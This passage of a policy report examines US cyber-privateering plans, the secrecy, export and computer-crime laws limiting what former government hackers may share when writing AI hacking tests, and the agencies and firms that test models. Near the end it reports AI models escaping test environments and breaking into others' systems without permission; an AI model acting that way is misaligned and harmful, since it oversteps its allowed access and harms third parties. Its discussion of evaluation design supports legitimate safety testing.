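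Large companies may decide that joining the programme isn't worth the trouble. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the same panel that participants would take on a lot of risk with little protection. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) argues that executives of companies big enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept that risk. One concern is liability under computer crime law. Companies have also worried that drug cartels, which the programme may target, would retaliate against their staff.

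### Would it add hackers or move them around?

The memorandum justifies the programme by the speed, scale and inventiveness of American companies and doesn't mention a shortage of government hackers. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* nevertheless presents the programme as a way to overcome such a shortage, and it could help do so.

The Cipher Brief's *How Alumni Engagement Can Help America's Cyber Agencies Address Talent Gaps* estimates that the NSA, Cyber Command and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, could have more than 10,000 alumni who haven't retired. Most were probably never operators, and CISA's work is defensive. But even if only one in twenty was an operator, that would be 500 people. Many won't return to a government salary, but a contractor could pay them more to work on government operations.

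The programme might also reach people who have never worked for an agency. Its procedures must accommodate both small and large companies, which CSIS argues could open a market that has long excluded small specialist firms. Good red-team testers already know how to move through a network without setting off alarms, although they have usually had a client to call when something went wrong.

On the other hand, the programme weakens one of the government's main attractions as an employer, the legal right to hack foreign targets. A participating company could offer some of the same work with better pay and without transferring staff to unrelated jobs. The procedures must require companies to show "proven performance of cyber operations". Few people outside government have lawfully broken into a system without its owner's consent, so companies will want to hire people who have done it in government.

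Operators who move straight from the military to a contractor don't increase the country's total number of operators. The Army estimates that replacing one costs about $400,000, so losing 20 would cost $8 million and leave gaps for years while their replacements trained. These moves would also shift effort from operations against foreign governments to operations against criminals, which may or may not be what the country needs most. The government would also have to keep some experienced people to judge the companies' proposals.

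Only uniformed personnel may currently do the military's "hands-on-keyboard" work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes a pilot that would let contractors break into systems using their own infrastructure, under Cyber Command's direction. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that some experts saw this as a way to expand the government's cyber ranks, while others feared reprisals against civilian infrastructure. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final bill. If the pilot goes ahead, operators could leave the military and do much the same job for a private-sector salary.

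The August programme probably won't draw many people out of government at first, because it has no visible budget and large companies are wary. But losing even a handful of master operators would hurt Cyber Command. The programme is likely to bring some former operators back to government work fairly quickly, since they need little training. It will add new operators much more slowly, if at all, because the memorandum doesn't require companies to train anyone.

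The programme's directors must submit their first status report to the White House in February 2027. The memorandum doesn't require them to say how many of the companies' operators came directly from government jobs, but they could easily ask the companies.

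## What the law lets people with hacking skill share

AI laboratories want experienced hackers to help test their models. Anyone who helps has to share something, such as a technique, code or a description of a real network. Several sets of rules limit what people can share and who can receive it. Some apply only to people who have worked for the government, while others apply to anyone who sends hacking tools abroad or holds a client's confidential information. Few restrict skill itself, so someone who can't share a particular exploit may still be free to invent a harder test problem.

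### Secrecy agreements

Everyone who gets a US security clearance signs Standard Form 312, a lifelong promise not to pass classified information to anyone the government hasn't authorised to have it. A signer who isn't sure whether something is classified has to ask an official before disclosing it.

People who work with signals intelligence usually sign a second agreement, Form 4414, which covers intelligence sources and methods. It adds a duty called prepublication review, which requires the signer to send the agency any writing that contains such information, or describes the activities behind it, before any uncleared person sees it. The agency has up to 30 working days to reply. The duty also applies to unpublished work. It covers "any writing or other preparation in any form", including fiction, so it could easily cover test code that a former NSA hacker emails to one laboratory.

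Writing that has nothing to do with intelligence work needs no review. But after ten years at the NSA, a hacker may find it hard to tell which habits came from classified work and which they could have picked up anywhere. A leak of classified material doesn't free them to discuss it, either. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers attribute to the NSA, including the EternalBlue exploit. Any student can now put EternalBlue in a hacking test, but a former employee who worked with it can't explain how the agency used it.

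Disclosing classified information about communications intelligence carries up to ten years in prison. Skipping the required prepublication review can cost an author money even if the work reveals nothing classified. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government could take his earnings from the book, although the government had not argued that it contained classified information. Five former officials later challenged the review system as too vague and too slow. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

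### Working for foreign governments

Former intelligence staff also face limits on who can employ them. Section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code applies to people in a "covered intelligence position", a post that the head of an agency has designated because it gives access to especially sensitive information. Contractors and military personnel assigned to an agency can also hold such posts, so the law may bind an exploit developer who has never been a government employee. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* says that its intelligence staff will learn, when they are hired, while they work there or when they leave, whether their post is covered.

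After leaving such a post, they can never do security-related work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria, and they have to wait 30 months before doing it for any other foreign government, including allies. The ban covers paid advice as well as employment, and it extends to companies that a foreign government controls or mostly finances. An operator who left the NSA last spring almost certainly couldn't advise Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, without a waiver.

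The head of the agency can grant a waiver for up to five years, and renew it, after deciding that the work won't harm national security. But time under a waiver doesn't count toward the 30-month waiting period. If the operator waits ten months and then works in London for two years on a waiver, 20 months of waiting remain when it expires.

Former agency employees who take security-related work for a foreign government must report it to their old agency at the start and then every year, with no end date. Knowingly breaking the ban or failing to report carries up to five years in prison. The agency must also revoke the clearance of anyone who deliberately fails to report or lies in a report.

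The original 2014 law only required people to report such jobs. The restrictions came later and apply to people who held covered posts on or after 15 March 2022, and the permanent ban started later still. A hacker who left the NSA in 2021 is therefore much freer to work abroad than one who left in 2023.

*ICD 712*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives agencies guidance on applying the law. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712* reproduces the official reasoning. Officials accept that some of this foreign work serves American interests, but they worry that other work gives foreign governments American expertise to use against those interests. That is a good argument for waivers, though a faster route for close allies would fit it even better.

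Former members of the armed forces fall under a narrower rule, section 989 of title 10. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, it covers security-related work for "a country of concern", its proxies or entities they control. A former Cyber Command operator who never held a covered intelligence post may therefore be able to help British testers sooner than a former NSA colleague with similar skills. Military retirees can face separate limits on foreign pay.

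### Arms-export rules and the 2021 settlement

The arms-export rules apply to Americans whether or not they have worked for the government. A company or person needs the State Department's approval to provide a "defense service" to a foreigner. The University of Washington's *Defense Service* reproduces the definition, which includes helping foreigners design, test, repair or use military items, or training them to do so, whether in the United States or abroad. Even a correspondence course for a foreign military unit can count.

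The government's list of military items includes some electronic systems and software designed for intelligence work. Controlled technical data does not include information that is already public or general principles that universities commonly teach. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

The best-known case about hackers involved Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked for US intelligence or the military. They went to the United Arab Emirates with an American contractor that had the State Department's approval. In 2016 they joined an Emirati company and kept hacking for the Emirati government without approval, although, according to the Justice Department, their former employer had warned them that they needed it. Their team built systems that could break into smartphones without the owner tapping anything. Reuters reported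 in 2019 that the wider operation, Project Raven, spied on activists, journalists and some Americans.

In September 2021 the three men agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them. Prosecutors had charged them with conspiring to break arms-export and computer crime laws, but agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. They lost their clearances for life and accepted limits on future hacking work. Six months later, Congress replaced the old reporting law with the 30-month ban.

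The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided how much the term "defense service" covers. Building phone exploits for a foreign intelligence agency without approval is clearly risky, but writing a practice network for a foreign company that tests AI models is much harder to classify. The State Department (2024) proposed to revise the definition, but in June 2026 the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Defense service*) still opened with the old wording.

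### Export controls on hacking tools

Hacking tools that aren't on the military list may come under the Commerce Department's export rules. These rules follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology to control. The arrangement isn't legally binding, but its members write the lists into their own laws.

In 2013 the members added "intrusion software", which roughly means software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's defences to take data, change it or run outside instructions. The control covers only the systems that create, deliver or command such software, and the technology for developing it. An exploit may therefore be uncontrolled even when the know-how behind it, or the platform that delivers it, is controlled.

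When the Commerce Department first proposed applying the control in 2015, security researchers protested that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer. The Wassenaar members agreed on exemptions in 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) then introduced the American version, on national security and anti-terrorism grounds, and the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2022) made final changes after public comments.

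The American version includes License Exception ACE, which lets people export these items without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. The table shows the main conditions, based on the August 2026 text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Who would receive the tool | Does ACE allow it? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest controls, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
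| The British government | Yes |
| The Chinese or Emirati government, or someone acting for it | No |
| An Israeli government body | Generally no, but its national incident-response team can receive items to deal with an incident or a reported flaw |
| A private company in China or Russia | Mostly no, with exceptions for banks, insurers, hospitals, US subsidiaries, flaw reporting and incident response |
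| A private company in France | Yes |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to think will use it on a system without permission | No |

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow group of exports, while the government said it covers most destinations. Both can be right, because most countries qualify but many buyers of hacking tools are governments in countries that don't. Someone who sends a test tool to an allied country will usually qualify, as long as they check who is receiving it and why.

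The rules can be stricter for people than for tools. An American company may be able to send a hacking tool to the British government without a licence, while an operator who recently left the NSA needs a waiver to explain a similar tool to that government.

Export law exempts vulnerability disclosure, which it defines as telling, or working with, the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix, so that they can fix it. The exemption doesn't cover a researcher who sends an unfixed flaw to a foreign laboratory as a test for its AI model. ACE probably covers the transfer if the laboratory is in London, but a researcher sending it to Beijing probably needs a licence.

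Publishing the material removes most of this problem, because the Commerce Department's rules generally don't apply to code and technology that anyone can get. Publishing a test is therefore legally simpler than sending it privately to one foreign company. But publishing also makes the test worse, since developers may train their models on the answers.

Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export too. ACE permits most such cases, though not for citizens of the most restricted countries. Serious violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the same maximum as under the arms-export rules.

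The US government can also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. An order like this stops a foreign tester from working with the models even if every task in the test is harmless.

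### Employers' and clients' secrets

Many hackers who have never held a clearance still can't share their best work, because somebody else owns it. Under US law, even an unclassified exploit can be a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know about it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Stealing one carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The owner can also sue for damages. Peter Williams pleaded guilty under this law.

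General skill is not a trade secret. A developer who has learned how phones manage memory can use that knowledge in the next job, but can't take the old employer's code. Unpublished techniques for defeating a particular defence fall between the two, and people can easily disagree about whether they belong to the developer or the company.

Even a researcher who works alone and found the flaw herself can't put an exploit in a test once she has sold exclusive rights to it. Under the $500,000 contract described earlier, she could lose the last $200,000 if the test exposed the flaw. A laboratory would have to pay her more than $200,000 for one test task to make the risk worthwhile, and the buyer might still sue her.

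Penetration testers sign confidentiality agreements with their clients. These usually cover the client's network layout and weaknesses, and the duty normally continues after a weakness is fixed. Breaking such an agreement is mostly a civil matter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone with a right to see information doesn't commit a computer crime merely by using it for the wrong purpose. A tester who breaks a confidentiality agreement may still lose a job and a career, because hiring in this field depends heavily on trust.

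### Computer crime law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorisation. It applies to everyone, with an exception for lawfully authorised work by US law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence ranges from one year for simple unauthorised access to ten years for deliberately causing serious damage, and victims can sue. The August 2026 memorandum on hacking foreign criminals relies on the government's power to authorise operations, so it does not authorise anyone outside the programme.

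Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't count. The policy gives researchers useful but fairly weak protection, because the department can change it and it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

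Someone who writes a hacking test for their own computers faces little risk under this law, because they can give themselves permission. The risk comes when a model under test reaches a computer outside the test. The Act generally requires intent, so an accident may not be a crime. The tester would have a harder time calling it an accident if the same model had escaped before and they had left the connection open.

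### British law

Britain is stricter with former intelligence staff. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services, including GCHQ, commit a crime if they disclose anything about their intelligence work without permission. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did harm, though they usually do for other officials and government contractors. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, couldn't defend his disclosures by arguing that they were in the public interest.

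The National Security Act 2023 has much heavier penalties for helping foreign states. Passing protected information to a foreign power can bring a life sentence, and passing a trade secret to one can bring 14 years in prison.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 resembles the American computer crime law and carries up to two years in prison for simple unauthorised access. Someone who never touches another person's system can also get up to two years for supplying a hacking tool they believe is likely to be used in a computer crime. Giving a tool to a reputable tester for use on a practice network should be safe, but posting it on a public website is less clearly safe.

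In December 2025, the Act had no defence for good-faith researchers, but Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at giving them one if they met certain safeguards. A defence written into law would protect researchers better than the American policy does, because a minister couldn't simply withdraw it. It would mostly help people who look for flaws in other people's systems, and wouldn't help a former GCHQ employee who wants to write a test.

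### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. In 2025, the governments taking part agreed on a voluntary code, which has no penalties. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, which draws on interviews with brokers, researchers and company leaders in autumn 2025, notes that the code puts "resellers, distributors, brokers, and system integrators" into one group. The Atlantic Council thinks this is too crude because rules for brokers may not work for resellers, and vice versa. A broker typically sells one component, such as an exploit, while a reseller may combine several products, add training and rename the package. A separate code for companies was still in progress.

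The Pall Mall code doesn't determine what an individual hacker may share. It could affect hackers indirectly if governments refuse to buy from companies that ignore it, because sellers would then have a commercial reason to check their customers. Without that pressure, the code depends on companies' goodwill, and those that do the most harm are probably the least willing to follow it.

### The dispute over cryptography

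An informal request from a powerful agency can matter more than a written code. In 2026 several laboratories found that their models were getting much better at the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government privately. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work.

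On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and didn't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. But they defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing such research won't stop adversaries.

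It isn't clear how far the companies have paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google had almost stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every laboratory had paused. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), said the joint statement appeared to confirm that both companies were still running tests.

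AFP's reading relies heavily on the line about not slowing research, which was Goldwasser's argument and doesn't describe what either company was doing that week. The statement does describe testing models' cryptographic ability before release as the companies' normal practice. The companies may have stopped looking for new attacks while still giving new models a standard set of problems, which would fit all the accounts, but neither has confirmed it.

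The NSA is also considering more lasting limits, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, the NSA would see important findings first, and commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA can't simply classify what a laboratory discovers on its own, because the US classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. In the early 1980s the agency faced a similar problem with university cryptographers and settled for a voluntary system in which they could send it their papers before publication. Today's laboratories have more reason to cooperate, because the June directive showed that the government can make a company switch off its best models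 within hours.

A clearance requirement would make laboratory researchers, who can now publish whatever their employer allows, sign the lifetime agreements described above. As a side effect, some of the few people outside government who understand both AI and code-breaking would have to ask an agency before helping to write a public test.

### Three people write a test

Suppose a laboratory in California wants to test whether its next model can cross a simulated company network and reach a file server without setting off an alarm. It asks three Americans to write a task each. One was an NSA operator until a year ago. Another develops exploits for a small firm and has just finished one that the firm sold exclusively to a defence contractor. The third is a penetration tester who recently tested a chain of clinics.

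| Person | Can use | Has to leave out | Needs permission from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former NSA operator | Public techniques, an invented network | The agency's tools, targets and methods | The NSA, if the task touches on intelligence work |
| Exploit developer | New practice software with flaws planted in it | The sold exploit and the firm's private techniques | The firm, and the contractor for anything it has bought |
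| Penetration tester | Common mistakes, an invented network | The clinics' layout, passwords and weaknesses | The testing firm, and the clinics for any of their details |

The operator's task may be the most realistic of the three and is likely to take the longest. Sending it for review is sensible because the operator's idea of how to avoid an alarm probably draws partly on what they learned at the NSA. If each review takes the full 30 working days, or six weeks, and the laboratory asks for two substantial changes that each need another review, the waiting adds up to 18 weeks. The laboratory may have released the model by then. The operator also can't ask a commercial AI model to tidy up a draft before the review, because that would disclose any classified information in the draft to the company running the model.

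The developer can start sooner. If the sold exploit relied on a mistake in how a phone handles images, the developer could write a small image program with a different mistake and ask the model to find it. That tests some of the same skill without using anything the contractor paid for. The firm should still approve the work, since many employment contracts give the employer rights to what its staff write. If the firm's contract is classified, the developer has to ask the government about anything that comes from the classified work, because the firm can't waive the government's secrecy rules.

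The tester has the fewest legal problems. Weak passwords and forgotten servers turn up in many companies, so a network with them doesn't identify the clinics. Changing the names on a copy of the clinics' real network wouldn't be enough, because an employee might recognise it and an attacker could learn from it. To have the model attack the clinics' actual website, the laboratory would need the same permissions as for any penetration test.

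The answers change if the customer is the British AI Security Institute. The operator would probably need an NSA waiver as well as the review, and would have to report the work every year. The developer's firm would have to check the export rules, though ACE would probably cover a tool that isn't on the military list. The tester would have to do little more than before to share the invented network.

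### Do the limits make public tests less realistic?

There are good reasons to leave working exploits out of tests. If 50 people at a laboratory and its contractors can open a test, and each has a 1% chance of leaking the exploit in it, there is about a 40% chance that somebody will. Criminals might then use it before the manufacturer has a fix. Limits on selling expertise also protect people outside the government, since Project Raven's targets in the Emirati case included journalists and activists.

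The main argument against the limits is that they hold back defenders more than attackers. Over 40 security experts made this argument about the June directive in a letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they wrote that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. The Atlantic Council's work on brokers gives the argument some support, since it describes sellers moving tools through countries with permissive rules, an option that testers who follow the law don't have.

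A public test loses more or less realism depending on what it is meant to measure. Testers don't need anyone's secrets to find out whether a model can discover a flaw and write an exploit. They can plant new flaws in new software, or use a real flaw that a manufacturer fixed after the model's training ended. Such tasks take money and expert time, but the law rarely prevents them.

Secrecy weakens tests of whole operations more than tests of their parts. The people who know how to stay hidden for months in a well-defended government network mostly learned it in secret, and they can't describe a real case or confirm that an invented one is accurate. A public test may therefore make the defenders too easy or too hard to fool, and the people most likely to notice can't explain what is wrong.

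A former operator who is unsure whether test material can be shared is safest turning the work down, and nobody counts the tests that go unwritten as a result. Section 3073a already lets agencies give former staff a written opinion on whether a job would break the rules. Offering a similar opinion on test material, with a reply in days, would prevent some of these losses without releasing anything secret.

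Agencies could also run the realistic tests themselves, with cleared staff and real tools, and publish only the scores. Outsiders would then have to trust results they couldn't check. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, without explaining why it keeps this secret.

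## Which organisations test AI models for hacking ability

The organisations that test how well AI models can hack include the NSA, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, a larger British institute, AI laboratories and the security firms they hire, and academic and non-profit groups. None has everything a tester would want. The NSA knows how real operations work but keeps its tests secret. Outside researchers often can't get a model before its public release, although they can publish what they like.

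### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave security agencies the main role in the US government's testing of AI models for hacking ability. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary scheme for getting access to models.

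The secret test is a "classified benchmarking process", which compares models' advanced cyber capabilities on a standard set of tasks. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. CISA also helps build the test. Its other jobs under the order are defensive, such as helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

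Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. That release may come months before the public one, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone in December, the government's 30 days start on 1 September at the earliest. Because 30 days is a maximum, the developer could hand the model over on 29 September and still comply with the order.

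The order creates no licensing requirement, and a developer can refuse access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a developer still can't refuse the label, which the NSA applies using a benchmark that the developer "can't see or contest". His reading fits the order's text, which doesn't require the developer's consent. Once a model is on sale, the NSA can presumably test it as any other customer could. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers might treat it as a warning.

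Developers also have reason to wonder how voluntary the rest is. Ten days after signing the order, the administration issued the export-control directive that made Anthropic switch off two models. The directive had a different legal basis, but companies are likely to consider it when deciding whether to cooperate with the NSA.

The agencies finished the access framework around the start of August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details, which left other researchers and allied governments unsure what it contained. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September.

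It is also unclear which companies take part. Two days after Trump signed the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of the 30-day arrangement, "I think they've all agreed", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). But in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wouldn't say which companies were involved or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. VandeHei wrote in December that the NSA had occasionally slowed unreleased models, which implies it had some kind of access by then. He named no sources and gave no examples.

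Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that the programme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can download them too, but only after release, when a warning is least useful because nobody can recall the copies. A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

### The NSA as tester and customer

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in 2023. According to Blaze Media's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*, the centre brought together the agency's scattered work on AI security and belonged to a part of the NSA that already worked with private companies. It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center because Trump ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

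The centre also helps the government use AI. In 2026 General Rudd set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, but the centre provides most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relayed a Politico story.

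"We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. Defense One noted that access could mean several things. The agency might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on a government system, or test the model against classified networks. Only the last is clearly a test, and it may test the network more than the model. The New York Times reported that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to probe the defences of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

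The agency is well suited to testing models because its operators know which mistakes get an intruder caught, and its developers know whether an exploit is reliable enough to use. It can also compare a model's work with that of its own staff on similar targets. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and people to test top models by attacking them. That may be too strong, since OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has described the Commerce Department's much smaller centre as capable of sophisticated testing. But Lehane isn't neutral, because OpenAI has worked with that centre for years and wants to keep doing so.

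Taxpayers pay for the NSA's tests, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it has a conflict of interest because it wants good hacking tools. If it finds a model useful against Chinese networks, it may prefer that few other people have it. It might also go easy on a company whose next model it needs. If a model under test finds a flaw in a widely used product, the NSA may want to exploit the flaw rather than have it fixed. The government's process for making that decision is also mostly secret. There is no public evidence that any of this has affected a test, but because the benchmark is classified, there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

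### The Commerce Department's centre

Until this summer, the government's main tester of unreleased models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a larger role in promoting American industry. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it would also lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security.

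By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having earlier signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because they can't tell whether a model that refuses to write an exploit could have written one, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal.

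CAISI, a civilian body, could also get help from people with hacking experience it lacked. Experts from other agencies could take part in its evaluations through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

In April the White House made CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, resign within days. In May it told the centre to take down its announcement of the three new agreements. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the executive order. These accounts come from unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new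 group work that CAISI was already doing. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and requires the agencies only to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. His best example was that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, warned American businesses about security weaknesses in the company's models, which a classified report couldn't have done.

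The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still has no permanent head. The director who took over in the spring resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre's reports on models had not resumed, although the agencies had finished the framework in August. At the $400,000 private salary that Senator Gillibrand cited, the centre's entire annual budget of $10 million would pay for 25 specialists.

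The government has stopped publishing its own assessments of particular models, which other people most need in order to compare them, but CAISSI is still doing other public work. In October it issued advice with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the centre.

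Like the NSA, the centre gets its money from taxpayers, but it depends on developers for early access to models and is supposed to promote the industry it tests. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, which could happen even if the critics are right.

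### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also commissioned the interviews with red-team firms described earlier. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. According to a comparison by the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, or roughly $80 million a year.

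The institute's cyber team tests whether models can find flaws, write exploits and carry out longer attacks on simulated networks. Companies give it early access voluntarily, and it can't block a release because it isn't a regulator. It publishes some of its results but keeps many of the tasks confidential.

From the start, the British government tried to bring together AI experts and hacking experts. The taskforce that became the institute hired researchers from AI laboratories and universities, and brought in Trail of Bits, a security research firm, to help with cyber work. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and the institute also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. These connections give the institute better access to operational knowledge than most civilian testers have, but they don't show how many of its staff have worked as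 operators. The Official Secrets Act still binds any who came from GCHQ.

British taxpayers fund the institute, so it is financially independent of the companies it tests. It is less independent in other ways, because Britain wants investment from those companies and nearly all the most capable models that the institute can't download are American. The June directive cut off allied agencies without warning. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the institute lost access to Anthropic's two newest models along with everyone else. Allies kept the older Mythos Preview. The directive also shut parts of the NSA out of Mythos 5 for a time, according to Defense One. The administration has since lifted the restrictions, but a decision in Washington can still end a British test of an American model.

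### Laboratories and the testers they pay

AI laboratories do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models' hacking ability before release. These teams have better access to the models than anyone else. They can test a model several times during training, turn off its safeguards, give it as much computing power as it can use and read the records of its attempts to see why it failed. An outside tester with two weeks and limited access may miss something the laboratory's own team finds.

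AI laboratories pay the salaries of their in-house testers, often partly in shares, and a bad result can delay a product worth billions of dollars. The usual worry is that these testers will find too little. But a company may also gain from an alarming result, because finding flaws that nobody else could find makes its model look very capable. Outsiders should therefore be careful with dramatic results as well as reassuring ones.

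Laboratory tests can also cause harm. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other people's systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had also reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Testers therefore need to know how to contain a model as well as how to assess its hacking ability.

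AI laboratories hire specialist firms partly because they don't have enough hackers of their own. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, builds hacking tests and simulated networks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used its work in reports on their models. Irregular announced $80 million in funding in 2025, with Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI, among the lead investors.

A hired firm is independent of the team that trained the model but depends on the company that pays it. A firm with three laboratory clients of equal size loses a third of its income if one leaves. The client usually decides which model the firm sees, for how long, and what the firm may publish. Penetration testers have a similar problem, but their clients generally want to find weaknesses before a criminal does, whereas a laboratory close to a release date may be less keen to find them.

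The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they choose. This fairly describes much of what the public gets to read, but "entirely" is too strong given the work of the American and British institutes.

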